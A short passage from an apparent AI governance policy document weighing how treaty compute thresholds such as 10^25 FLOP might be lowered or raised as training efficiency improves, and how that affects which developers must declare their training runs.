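The draft gives a different reason for lowering thresholds. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would bring in smaller developers and give more of them a reason to keep their runs below the threshold.

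*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends a threshold slightly above the largest current models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so the leading developers would jump well past the threshold. But smaller developers would train models of that size a few years later, and some of their runs would fall close to the threshold. The treaty body could raise the threshold again to keep it away from these runs, but it would then receive no declarations from the smaller developers.
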